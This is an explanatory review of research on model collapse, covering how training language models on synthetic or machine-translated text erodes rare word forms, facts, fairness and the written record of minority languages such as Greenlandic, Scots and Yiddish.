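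Schaeffer and colleagues then ask which results apply to the way leading laboratories pretrain their models. They list five realistic conditions: computing power grows, datasets grow, data quality improves, synthetic data accumulate beside human data, and the human share falls. The most catastrophic results come from setups that break these conditions, usually by deleting all earlier data. They therefore predict that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. Schaeffer also co-wrote both of the papers on accumulation, so the three papers are not independent sources, although anyone can check the proofs.

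In the word-counting model, the time to total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. Their best-known figure comes from this model. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they write, people could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun. The same calculation gives tens of thousands of generations for a corpus of 35,000 words, so total collapse is no practical threat there either, but it gives fewer than ten generations for a fact that appears in five sentences.

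Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose real tail data, though they say nobody knows how much or how fast, and they expect the harm to fall disproportionately on subgroups. Their optimism is about average error in very large models. Several of the conditions it depends on also fail in a small domain, where the stock of human text may hardly grow and few people can judge its quality.

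### Whether small communities are hit first

In *Position*, a paper on model collapse and low-resource communities, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that these communities will suffer first and most severely, whichever definition of collapse is used. Their argument has three main steps, some better supported than others.

Keeping human data helps small domains least partly because synthetic text can easily overwhelm a small stock of human text. Adding 35,000 synthetic words would barely change an English corpus but would halve the human share of the corpus from Papua New Guinea. Laboratories hold collections of text from before language models became widespread, which cannot contain model output. But Jarvis and colleagues point out that these collections mainly protect languages that already had plenty of text online.

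Getting more human data is also expensive. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people for the text in a training dataset, even at conservative wages, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. They add that each improvement takes more data when some of it is synthetic. In their example, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data if all of it is human, but 100 times as much if 10% is synthetic.

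That example assumes very poor synthetic data, with a *c*² of about 0.9 in the formula from Dohmatob and colleagues. If *c*² were 0.1, the developer would need only about 10% more data than with human examples alone. So the need for extra data is a strong argument only where models write badly. Greenlandic is probably closer to that case, since models have had little text to learn it from.

Developers who cannot afford human data should sometimes use synthetic data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compares human-labelled and synthetic examples for training text classifiers. Adding human examples kept improving the results up to 400 examples, while the benefit of synthetic ones levelled off. The gap reached 10% in low- and medium-resource languages, compared with 5% in high-resource ones. The paper still recommends synthetic examples where human labels are hard to get.

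*BhashaKritika* (2025) is more positive about synthetic text. The researchers trained a model on 15 billion tokens of web text in Indian languages, then continued training it on either the same text or synthetic text. The synthetic version scored slightly higher, for example 0.499 against 0.491 on judging sentiment. But several of the tests offer only two answers, so guessing would score about 0.5, and the comparison is weak evidence of which text helped the model more.

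Third, Jarvis and colleagues predict, but have not measured, that small languages will have a higher synthetic share. The amount of human text online depends on a community's wealth and access to technology. Generating text is cheap, so the amount of synthetic text should follow population more closely. Suppose two communities of equal size each publish 100 synthetic pages, but one has 1,000 human pages and the other has 100. The synthetic shares are 9% and 50%. Because the formula for strong collapse squares the share, the lasting error would be about 30 times higher in the community with fewer human pages, even if the synthetic text were equally good.

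They also describe a case where this does not happen. If synthetic text is spread across languages in the same proportions as human text, every language has the same synthetic share, and high-resource languages may even be affected first. That fits the table above, where a small synthetic share matters most to the largest datasets. Users also tell a model which language to write in, so its output need not drift towards English as unprompted text might. On the other hand, a community may feel pushed to publish synthetic text to keep its language represented in the training data.

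Jarvis and colleagues' own experiment adds little to this. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of sentences in several Latin-alphabet languages. English and French sentences were easier to predict than Indonesian and Albanian ones, which puts the latter nearer the tail. After the researchers added generated sentences, perplexity fell in every language and the distributions began to overlap, which they interpret as a sign of growing uniformity. The sample sizes are unclear because the figure's caption gives 15,000 original and 5,000 generated sentences per language, while the main text gives 16,000 and 2,000. The caption also lists Swedish and Polish as the worst affected, although the text's examples of tail languages are Indonesian and Albanian. As described, the experiment does not follow a chain of newly trained models. The researchers call it preliminary, and it is best read as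 an illustration of their hypothesis.

They acknowledge the objections that the most extreme results come from small datasets, that models may stabilise after some generations, and that apparent collapse could be a symptom of the resource gap between communities. They also admit that they define collapse as the declining value of data when they discuss cost and as the loss of the tail when they discuss culture.

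The most interesting objection is that iterated learning might improve a language. In experiments with people, it can make a language more regular and easier to learn. It might also remove falsehoods, since there are many ways to be wrong and no single error should come to dominate. That last argument fails when models share a bias, as they may over *-sima-*. Jarvis and colleagues reply that languages passed along chains of people can lose expressive power too, unless something brings forgotten words back. The more a language has lost, the more new text is needed to restore it, and the communities that lose the most are probably the least able to produce that text.

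## What models lose first: rare forms, facts and minority views

Guo and colleagues tested whether iterated learning makes language more regular in models, as it can in people. They used two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and began with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so errors could reach the next generation only through the text. They ran each condition five times.

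### Regular verbs and vanishing questions

The researchers followed 200 English verbs, half of them irregular. Rare verbs changed first. The models were writing *wringed* for *wrung* by the third generation, but *goed* for *went* did not appear until the tenth. By then irregular forms had fallen by 43%.

| LLaMA-2-7B | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
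| Regular verb forms, English | 62% | 69% | 87% | 71% |
| Regular verb forms, German | 48% | 53% | 70% | 55% |
| Regular verb forms, Turkish | 71% | 77% | 91% | 79% |
| Compositionality, English | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Distinct words in use | 28,412 | 23,247 | 14,209 | 22,847 |

In the filtered run, a larger model scored each generation's passages and the researchers trained on the best 70%. Keeping a random 70% instead had almost no effect. Mistral-7B showed the same changes, slightly more slowly.

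For German and Turkish, the researchers checked forms against UniMorph, a database of word forms, and did not ask speakers. Their example of a German error is *backte* as the past tense of *backen* (to bake), where they expect *buk*. But *backte* is the ordinary form in German today, and *buk* sounds old-fashioned. One verb out of 75 is weak evidence, but some of the rise in German may be a move towards current usage.

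Compositionality here means that sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. In the researchers' example, a sentence about Mary giving John a book and one about a teacher giving a student a prize have similar meanings and put their parts in the same order. The score is the correlation between the two kinds of similarity, and it rose for three generations before it fell. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to copying that removes exceptions, which makes the remaining patterns more consistent, and the fall to further copying that removes patterns the language needs to express different things. Anyone who checked only at generation 3 would have concluded that self-training was improving the model's English.

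The early rise might simply have come from the model tidying messy human text. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the run with passages from an artificial, fully regular grammar. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. A rise of 0.02 is weak evidence against the tidying explanation, but the later fall is clear in both runs.

They also read a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as narrowing, but the halved vocabulary is better evidence of that. The exponent describes how steeply word frequency drops from the most common word downwards, so a lower value means a flatter distribution, which on its own suggests the opposite of narrowing.

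They also tracked 50 English sentence constructions. The rarest quarter kept 32% of their original variety, measured as entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions lost half their variety after about three generations, and cleft sentences such as "It was Mary who called" after about four. Simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted all ten generations. Rarity explains much of this order, but the constructions lost early were also ones that make sense only in context. A cleft sentence corrects or contrasts with something the reader already has in mind, and a model can keep writing grammatical sentences without ever using one.

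*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) argues that rarity matters less than grammatical structure in determining which forms models lose. Liu ranked 17 features of English by "structural depth", roughly the number of nested grammatical relations each one needs. "However" needs none, a passive two and a subjunctive three. Liu then trained five small models, ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Pythia-2.8B, on their own output. By generation 10 of the GPT-2 run, the frequency of words like "however" and "moreover" had more than doubled, while hedges such as "perhaps" were up 44% and dashes 29%. Question marks had fallen by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%.

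Standard measures of complexity rose despite these losses. Words in the GPT-2 text became 25% longer, the parser's sentence trees became 45% deeper, and the share of different words in a 100-word stretch rose from 89% to 98%. When Liu fine-tuned GPT-2 on fresh human text for as many generations, the link between depth and loss disappeared, so further training alone does not explain the link.

Across all five models, the rate of loss had a correlation of 0.54 with depth and 0.23 with frequency. In GPT-2 alone, the link with depth was not statistically significant. The depth ranking also involves some judgement. Liu gives irregular past tenses a depth of two because they cluster in embedded clauses in the sample, though "she went" needs no such clause. These past tenses fell by 52% in GPT-2 but rose by 18% in Pythia-1.4B, where question marks also rose, by 44%. All 32 prompts were openings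 of statements, which discourages questions from the start.

The two studies disagree less about the passive than their conclusions suggest, because their different measures could easily reflect the same decline. Guo and colleagues list the passive among the five most resilient constructions because it kept more than half its variety until generation 9. Liu calls a 56% fall by generation 10 a collapse.

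Greenlandic is polysynthetic, so it can express inside one word what English puts in a separate clause. Liu's scale would need reworking for such languages, as Liu acknowledges. Frequency is easier to transfer to other languages, since anyone with a corpus can count forms.

### The count can survive when the meaning does not

Counting forms can miss losses within a form. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) showed this with pictures of clothing. They trained a series of image models, each on a small mixture of real pictures and the previous model's output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

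The researchers had deliberately altered generated pictures before reusing them. This moved some other garments just inside the "bag" category and moved typical bags away from its centre. The added garments hid the fact that other pictures had left the category.

Something similar could happen to the Greenlandic suffix *-sima-*. If models increasingly use it as a plain past tense, its count may hold steady or even rise while its older meaning of a lasting result disappears. A program that counts suffixes would not detect this loss, and only someone who reads the sentences in context could.

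### Well-formed answers that are wrong

Models can lose facts in the same hard-to-notice way. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text and the model's own continuations of that text. The continuations made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the training text in separate runs. After each generation, they asked the model 500 exam questions on five subjects, such as geography and world religions.

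They use "knowledge collapse" to mean a decline in three stages. At first the model answers reliably and in the requested form. Then its answers become less accurate but keep that form. Finally accuracy drops to 28% or less, close to the 25% that guessing would give, and the text becomes incoherent. When trained only on synthetic text, the model reached the second stage within a few generations and went on to the third. With 50% synthetic text it reached the second stage around the middle of the run, and with 25% later still.

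One question asked what the kshatriyas (the warrior class) and the shramanas (wandering ascetics) of ancient India both opposed. The correct answer is Brahminic orthodoxy. In the 50% run, the model answered as follows:

| Generation | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bhakti devotionals (wrong) | 0.772 |
| 1 | Brahminic orthodoxy (right) | 0.950 |
| 4 | Brahminic orthodoxy (right) | 0.875 |
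| 6 | Legalistic asceticism (wrong) | 0.901 |
| 11 | Legalistic asceticism (wrong) | 0.981 |

The last column is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. It was higher for the wrong answer at generation 11 than for the right one at generation 4, so a developer who used it to flag doubtful answers would have flagged the right answer before the wrong one. In the fully synthetic run, the answer at generation 11 was gibberish, and the model gave it a probability of 0.001. Total breakdown like this is easy to detect, but a resident who asks about the fine for letting a dog off its lead is more likely to be misled at the middle stage, when the model still replies with a plausible sum.

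A single question is weak evidence, since the untouched model in the same table started out wrong. The paper's other worked example, about Spanish motives in the Americas, is inconsistent. Generation 0 is the same untouched model in every run, yet it gives the right answer in two runs and a wrong one in the third.

All three runs included synthetic text, so without a human-only run we can't tell how much a small model forgets just from repeated fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Some of the apparent forgetting also depended on the prompt format. On American history, accuracy collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but held up until about generation 8 when it asked for a short answer. A model that fails to produce a fact in one format may still be able to produce it in another.

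Keisha and colleagues report a promising fix. When they replaced the general Wikipedia text with passages about religion, accuracy on the religion questions fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84. But half of that training text was still human writing about religion, which they could select from Wikipedia. Anyone who wanted to protect a model's knowledge of one district's plant remedies would first have to get people to write them down.

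### Male nurses and the missing *présidentes*

None of these experiments tracked minority opinions, and the nearest evidence concerns people whose job is unusual for their gender. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used 27,752 short biographies written by people, spread evenly over 28 professions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, first on the human biographies and then for five rounds on biographies it had written itself.

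After each round, the researchers gave the model held-out human biographies and asked it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared the model's accuracy on men's and women's biographies, then averaged the squared differences. A higher average means more unequal treatment.

In the main run, the model wrote each new biography by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human-written one. The gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds, as the model became relatively worse at recognising people who did not fit the stereotype, such as male nurses and female professors.

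Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines, which they call fairness collapse. The first round supports this, since the gap rose to 15.8 while the model's score on a broad exam barely moved, from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round the exam score had fallen to 32.1%, a drop large enough to reveal that something was wrong. They also note that perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and increasingly uniform text is easier to predict.

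In a second run, where the model wrote from a few example biographies, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth. Accuracy on the professions fell from 80% to 72%, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model was getting worse at recognising everyone's profession. In two further runs, the researchers restarted from an earlier model each round, and the gap ended at about 18 and 19. Three of the four runs ended with a clearly larger gap, although in one of them it swung between 14 and 18 from one round to the next.

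Gender bias can also remove a word from a model's output. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes translation systems that translated the English "president" as the masculine *président* far more often than as the feminine *présidente*. The feminine plural, *présidentes*, disappeared from their output. French speakers need that form to refer to several women presidents, even if it rarely appears in the training text.

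Vanmassenhove uses the example to illustrate the effect of repeated training, but the loss occurred after only one round. In the original experiment, reported in *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained systems on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament and then had them translate the same English sentences into French. This was an easy test, because the human translation of every sentence was in the training data. Even so, words outside the 2,000 most common made up 13.6% of the human French but only 10.9% to 11.8% of the machine French. If a word is translated one way in most of the training data, a system that always picks the most likely translation can end up using only that one after a single round.

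### When the random numbers repeat

A technical detail casts doubt on how fast some chains of models really degrade. Programs that sample text need random numbers. Researchers often fix a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence, so that others can repeat the run. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that a fixed seed can itself destroy variety. (This is a different Liu from the author of the study of syntax.)

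They used vLLM, a popular program for running language models. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number *q* for every token in the vocabulary, from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and picks the token with the largest ratio of probability to *q*. For a single text this is a perfectly fair lottery. But if a researcher sends a batch of prompts with one seed, every prompt gets the same draws at the same position. A token with a very small *q* then wins in many unrelated texts at once. If its draw is *x* and its probability is *p*, it wins in roughly this share of them:

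$$w_x(p) = \exp\left(-x\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 10% but, because of a lucky draw of 0.05, appears in about 64% of the texts. The next model trains on those texts and raises the token's probability to, say, 30%. If that model reuses the same random numbers, the token appears in 89% of its texts, instead of the 30% expected on average with new numbers, and the model after that learns it even more strongly.

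Liu and Han tested this by running the same chain under four rules for assigning seeds. In each generation a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a fresh copy of the original trained on 2,100 of the results. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were unique, at the start and after three generations:

| Same draws for every prompt? | Same draws in every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
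|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.98 → 0.15 | 0.98 → 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| No | No | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The code for the first two rows differs by one line. Only draws that were both shared and repeated caused the fast loss. This happened in seven models from five families. When each prompt had its own seed, all seven models kept at least 98% of their four-word sequences unique.

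Some of the damage also outlasted the faulty sampling. When the researchers gave each prompt its own seed again, the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model recovered much of its variety, but 46% of its texts still contained a stock phrase it had learned from an accident of the random numbers.

Model collapse is still a real effect. With separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested still drifted slowly, as the theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, but their variety scores stayed high because the incoherent outputs all differed from each other. Most of the chains ran only once, with models of one to four billion parameters. The fast loss did not occur in the two models tested at a lower temperature.

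Liu and Han looked for the same fault in one published experiment, in which Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B. The experiment's script sent batches of identical empty prompts with a shared seed, and the seeds started again from zero in every generation. In one released dataset, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared between 54 and 60 times. Liu and Han do not claim to know how much this affected the results. The fault cannot affect the formulas for the bell curve, which assume independent draws.

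Other experiments need checking one at a time. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which in its standard form uses no random draws, so shared seeds are an unlikely explanation for the jackrabbits. Keisha and colleagues fixed their seeds, but that does no harm if each prompt still gets its own random draws. Their worst outputs also repeat a phrase within a single text, whereas a shared seed puts the same phrase into many different texts. The vocabulary in Guo and colleagues' runs shrank gradually, by 6% in the first generation and 18% by the third, which looks more like slow drift.

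Two common safeguards would not detect seed reuse across generations. Guo and colleagues ran every condition with five seeds, but each run could still have reused its own seed from one generation to the next. Liu's comparison run on human text can't reveal the reuse either, because it never trained on sampled text. Researchers can check for reuse by reading the code that generated the text or by looking for unrelated passages that begin with the same words.

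### Languages that nobody has tested this way

The recursive experiments on text used English, apart from Guo and colleagues' verb tests in German and Turkish. Turkish builds long words from suffixes, as Greenlandic does, but it has tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text online. None of these experiments started with a low-resource language and had its speakers judge the results. Such an experiment may exist, but none seems to be well known.

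None of these studies tracked word forms, facts and bias together in one chain, so the order in which models lose them is unknown. A model might start to get the town's dog fine wrong long before or long after it starts writing *goed*.

The results in English could mislead in either direction. A model that starts with weak Greenlandic has fewer rare forms to lose, and its first generation may already contain more errors than an English model makes after ten generations. It might also regularise forms that speakers are regularising too, as with *backte*, and an outdated reference table would then count a correct form as damage. To tell these cases apart, speakers would have to read text from several generations, without knowing which generation each text came from, and judge whether each sentence is acceptable and what it means.

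## Minority languages: how machine translation enters the written record

In a laboratory, researchers choose what each model trains on and know how much of it came from an earlier model. Nobody has that control on the web, where crawlers collect machine-translated pages that then become training data for the next translation model. Researchers have measured the steps of this cycle separately, often in different languages. No well-known study follows a single mistranslation through every step, so the case for worrying about the cycle depends on the evidence for each one.

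### Translated pages on the web

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early estimate of how much web text is machine translated. They took pairs of matching sentences in different languages from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and grouped the pairs that shared a sentence. For example, an English sentence matched with one in Spanish and another in Portuguese formed a group of three. The collection held 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

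The more languages a group contained, the worse its translations were. On COMET, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation, sentences in groups of eight or more languages scored 68.3 on average, compared with 74.5 for sentences with a translation in just one other language. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that machines produced the large groups. Small languages mostly appear in these large groups. The average sentence belonged to a group of 4.0 languages in the ten languages with the most text, and to a group of 8.6 in the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translated text in the smaller languages, and a large part of all the web text in them.

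Groups of three or more languages contained 57.1% of the translated sentences in the study's collection, not 57.1% of the web. Only 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation.

The conclusion about small languages is partly an extrapolation. The quality scores come from English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. For the 36 smallest of the 90 languages, the researchers could not calculate the share of sentences that had a translation. They don't expect the pattern to hold in languages that no translator supports. The web pages they studied date from 2017 to early 2020, before chatbots made bulk text easy to produce, so the share today could well be higher.

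Machine translation also changes the mix of topics in a small language's written record. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences with one translation but 40.1% of those with the most translations, while law and government fell from 7.2% to 4.8%. The researchers looked up a sample of the opinion sentences and found that most came from low-effort articles, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that site owners write these articles in English to earn advertising money, then translate them into many languages to earn more.

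### Wikipedia editions with hardly any writers

Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text in many small languages, and developers often treat it as a model of good writing. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on every edition except the English one, using filters that developers normally apply to messy web pages. One filter deletes text in the wrong alphabet, and two others delete articles that duplicate or nearly duplicate another.

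The filters removed 29.36% of all articles but only 11.68% of the characters. Almost all the removed articles were near-duplicates. In Pangasinan, a Philippine language, the articles on several regions repeat the same few sentences with different names and population figures. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles to the filter for exact duplicates, and many of these contained only the word *Ìtokasí* ("reference"). Cebuano, another Philippine language, has the largest edition after English, with 6.1 million articles. Bots wrote about 99% of them, and the near-duplicate filter removed 80%.

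A small edition can still be good. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four quality tiers, and the editions in 113 of the languages with the least data reached the top tier, which suggests that dedicated volunteers look after them.

But these filters detect repetition, not bad language. They would pass a Greenlandic article full of invented words if no other article contained the same ones. Greenlandic Wikipedia contained such articles. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, drawing on Jacob Judah's September 2025 report in MIT Technology Review, says that people who did not speak Greenlandic had largely filled the site using machine translation. The articles contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders.

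Wikimedia's Language Committee decides which language editions of Wikipedia open and close. On 12 September 2025 one of its members announced that the Greenlandic edition would close. According to the decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-made text came first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate. The one active administrator, who had academic training in Greenlandic, had to keep finding and deleting it. The committee member also mentioned a seemingly negative attitude in Greenland to the project, and the risk that nonsense would misrepresent the language.

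This is good evidence that machine translation put bad Greenlandic on a prominent site. It does not show that a later translation system was trained on those articles, because companies rarely publish lists of their training data.

An American teenager who didn't speak Scots did similar damage to the Scots edition, writing articles for it for years before a Reddit user discovered this in August 2020. Rivero (2020), in *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem*, describes the articles as English "with a put-on Scottish accent" that ignored real Scots grammar and vocabulary, and attributes most of the edition to the teenager. Other counts put the teenager's share at nearly 23,000 articles, or about a third.

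A single author who repeats the same errors in thousands of articles can mislead a model as badly as machine translation can. The Scots and Greenlandic editions differed more in what happened afterwards. Within days, 74 people had joined a group to repair the Scots edition and planned a first editing session. Editors later deleted most of the teenager's articles, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. The Greenlandic edition had one administrator and no such group.

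### From web page to training set

Developers sort crawled web pages by language using a language identifier, a program that guesses what language a text is in. Identifiers make more mistakes with small languages, and some were trained on Wikipedia. Tatariya and colleagues point out that these include the identifier in CCNet, a widely used set of tools for sorting Common Crawl. An identifier trained on the teenager's Scots articles might accept more mock Scots from elsewhere on the web and reject real Scots.

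Developers of machine translation systems also need matching sentences in two languages, and the software that finds them can favour machine translations. Thompson and colleagues tested LASER, the program used to find the sentence pairs in their study, on human and machine translations of the same texts. It gave the machine translations similarity scores about 2.8 points higher on average. They tested only large languages, but if the same holds for small ones, this selection makes machine translations a larger share of the training data than of the web.

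Yiddish is a Germanic language with about a million speakers. It is written in Hebrew letters and has many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic. In *MAMELOSHNLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) audited the whole Yiddish part of mC4, a public collection of web text in 101 languages that Google researchers built to train a model called mT5. The Yiddish part contains 143,708 pages from 7,621 websites.

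| Kind of page | Pages | Share | Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% | 10.2% |
| Suspected machine translation | 42,765 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| Hebrew labelled as Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% | not measured |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The last column counts content words only, which leaves out common words such as "the" and "with".

Katz and colleagues began their search for machine translation with web addresses. A site that translates itself automatically often has a Yiddish version at an address such as yi.itsmygame.org, alongside versions in many other languages. But the Yiddish newspaper *Forverts* also has a language label in its address, so the label alone doesn't show that a site is machine-translated. The researchers therefore sampled 50 suspected sites and 50 known Yiddish sites and counted each site's language versions. The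 suspected sites averaged 25, while the known Yiddish sites averaged fewer than one besides their own.

They also inspected several hundred sites by hand. Most of the suspected ones offered gambling, games, pornography or bulk advertising articles. Such pages are unusually easy to dismiss in Yiddish, because most of its native speakers today belong to strictly Orthodox Jewish communities that are very unlikely to publish them. An auditor of Greenlandic or Swahili could not dismiss a gambling site so quickly. A few of the suspected pages may still be genuine, since some governments publish information in many languages, including Yiddish.

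Hebrew needed a different test because it shares its alphabet with Yiddish. The researchers trained a classifier on short letter sequences from the Hebrew and Yiddish Wikipedias. They then compared its results with the language codes in web addresses, which it had not been given. The two matched on 99.6% of about 50,000 pages.

The vocabulary count independently checks the first two rows of the table. The researchers sorted those pages by web address alone, and the suspected translations contained only about a third as many words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin as the known Yiddish pages. Translators tend to replace these words with Germanic or international ones. The "other" row consists of very short fragments, multilingual pages and small Yiddish sites that the researchers had not catalogued, so the true shares of both native and machine-translated text are probably somewhat higher than in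 the table.

Jarvis and colleagues predicted that small languages would have a high share of synthetic text. The Yiddish figure is consistent with that prediction, but testing it would require the same audit in a large language.

### What the next model learns

Katz and colleagues replaced the web collection with one they could vouch for, containing 915 million words, about three times as many as the Yiddish part of mC4. About 79% come from more than 12,000 books in the digital library of the Yiddish Book Center, which software had converted from scans to text. Another 19% come from two discussion forums, mostly Ivelt. The rest come from newspapers, a translation of the Hebrew Bible and the Yiddish Wikipedia, which provides only 0.3%.

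They then continued training Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on this collection and a little English, which took about 207 hours on one graphics processor. When the original Llama translated English into Yiddish, 1.6% of its content words were of Hebrew or Aramaic origin, compared with 4.7% for the retrained model. The figure was 6.2% in the Yiddish originals of the same sentences, which native speakers had written. The original Llama often replaced *mishpokhe*, the usual word for "family", with a more German-sounding alternative.

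Grammar improved less evenly. The retrained model gave the correct dictionary form of past participles, which are often irregular, 51% of the time, compared with 5% for the original. Both were right about 85% of the time on regular forms of "to have". On the highly irregular verb "to be", the retrained model was right only 20% of the time, up from 9%, even after training on hundreds of millions of reliable words.

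The word counts are consistent with machine translation having caused the original model's weakness. Compared with native text of the same kind, machine-translated web pages had about a third as many words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin, and Llama's translations had about a quarter as many. But a model trained heavily on German might produce Germanised Yiddish even if all its Yiddish training text were genuine, just as a model trained heavily on English might misuse *-sima-*. The comparison of Llama before and after retraining also can't separate the benefit of cleaner text from the benefit of more text.

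Experiments that change only the filtering give better evidence on this step. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models on the Wikipedias of 50 languages, once on all the text and once on the filtered text, and tested how well they sorted passages by topic. Most scores changed little, even though the filtered models had less text to learn from. The Cebuano score improved by 12%. Models trained on random selections of articles the same size as the filtered sets did worse on average, so the filters were removing text of little value.

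Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, was an exception. Removing near-duplicates cut 54% of its 13,000 articles, and its score fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead adapted XLM-R, a larger model already trained on many other languages, filtering raised the Acehnese score by 0.08. A model trained from scratch may need even repetitive text, while one with earlier training in other languages can do better with less text of higher quality.

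David Yarowsky, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Rivero in 2020 that training machine translation systems on such systems' output reinforces their existing failings "like an echo chamber". The evidence from Yiddish and Cebuano supports this for one round of training. How fast the damage grows over several rounds on the real web is still unknown.

### Tests that contain the same errors

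Tests in the minority language may not reveal such damage, because many of them are themselves translations. Translating an English test costs much less than writing a new one. Machine-translated questions don't test the words that the translator avoids, so a model that can't interpret *mishpokhe* loses no marks if the test always uses the German-sounding word. It may even score higher than a model trained on books, because the questions resemble the web text it was trained on.

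Katz and colleagues compared their model with five others on tests of different origins:

| Test | Origin of the Yiddish | Retrained model | Original Llama | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-Yiddish translation | Yiddish writers | 75.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| English-to-Yiddish translation | translation from English | 78.5 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Finding names | Holocaust documents | 41.3 | 34.2 | 31.7 |
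| Finding names | Yiddish Wikipedia | 59.7 | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| Recognising paraphrases | machine translation | 62.9 | 55.8 | 75.2 |
| Choosing the sensible ending | machine translation | 47.1 | 45.0 | 50.3 |

The retrained model scored highest by a clear margin on text that Yiddish speakers had written, but lost to another model on both machine-translated tests. A developer who had only the machine-translated tests would have concluded that books and forums were poor training data.

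The ranking could also have arisen because the last two tests require reasoning as well as Yiddish, and the extra training taught only Yiddish. The last test is weak evidence in any case, because it offers two possible endings and no model scored meaningfully above the 50 or so expected from guessing. On the paraphrase test, the original Llama scored exactly 55.8 whether it saw one, three or five worked examples, as it would if it gave the same answer to every question.

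Automatic scoring can hide the fault even when the test is good. Both translation tests in the table use COMET, whose scores for individual sentences had a correlation of only 0.23 with how many of the expected Hebrew and Aramaic words a translation contained. A translation can therefore lack many of these characteristic Yiddish words and still score well.

Katz and colleagues built their own test from articles that existed in both Yiddish and English. Yiddish writers had published them in *Forverts* and in *In geveb*, a journal of Yiddish studies. The team matched the sentences into 5,287 pairs and kept all of these articles out of the training data. Few small languages have such publications. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, told Rivero that developers often test their models against Wikipedia, so tools improve fastest in languages that already have good Wikipedia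 editions.

### When synthetic translations help

Despite these problems, developers of translation systems for small languages have used synthetic text successfully for about ten years, mainly through back-translation. Suppose a developer wants to translate English into Swahili and has plenty of Swahili text, but only 1,000 sentences with English translations. The developer uses the 1,000 pairs to train a Swahili-to-English model and has it translate the rest of the Swahili. The developer then pairs each rough English translation with its Swahili original and trains the English-to-Swahili model on these pairs, so that it learns to write Swahili from sentences written by people.

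When the Swahili on a web page is machine-translated, a model that trains on the page learns to write like the translation system.

Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, tested the method on current language models. In tests with only 1,000 translated pairs and extra text in Odia (an Indian language) and Swahili, back-translating the extra text scored 7.7 to 16.4 points higher than continuing to train the model on it. With one way of generating the intermediate translations, it also beat a model that had ten times as many human-translated pairs. Across five low-resource languages and two models, back-translation improved translation into those languages by 16% to 173% over training on the human pairs alone.

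The largest percentages probably reflect very low starting scores. The measure was XCOMET, which is related to the program whose scores barely reflected the missing Yiddish words, so speakers' judgements would also be useful. Still, back-translation is less likely than web text to cause that loss of words, because a person wrote every sentence the model learns to produce.

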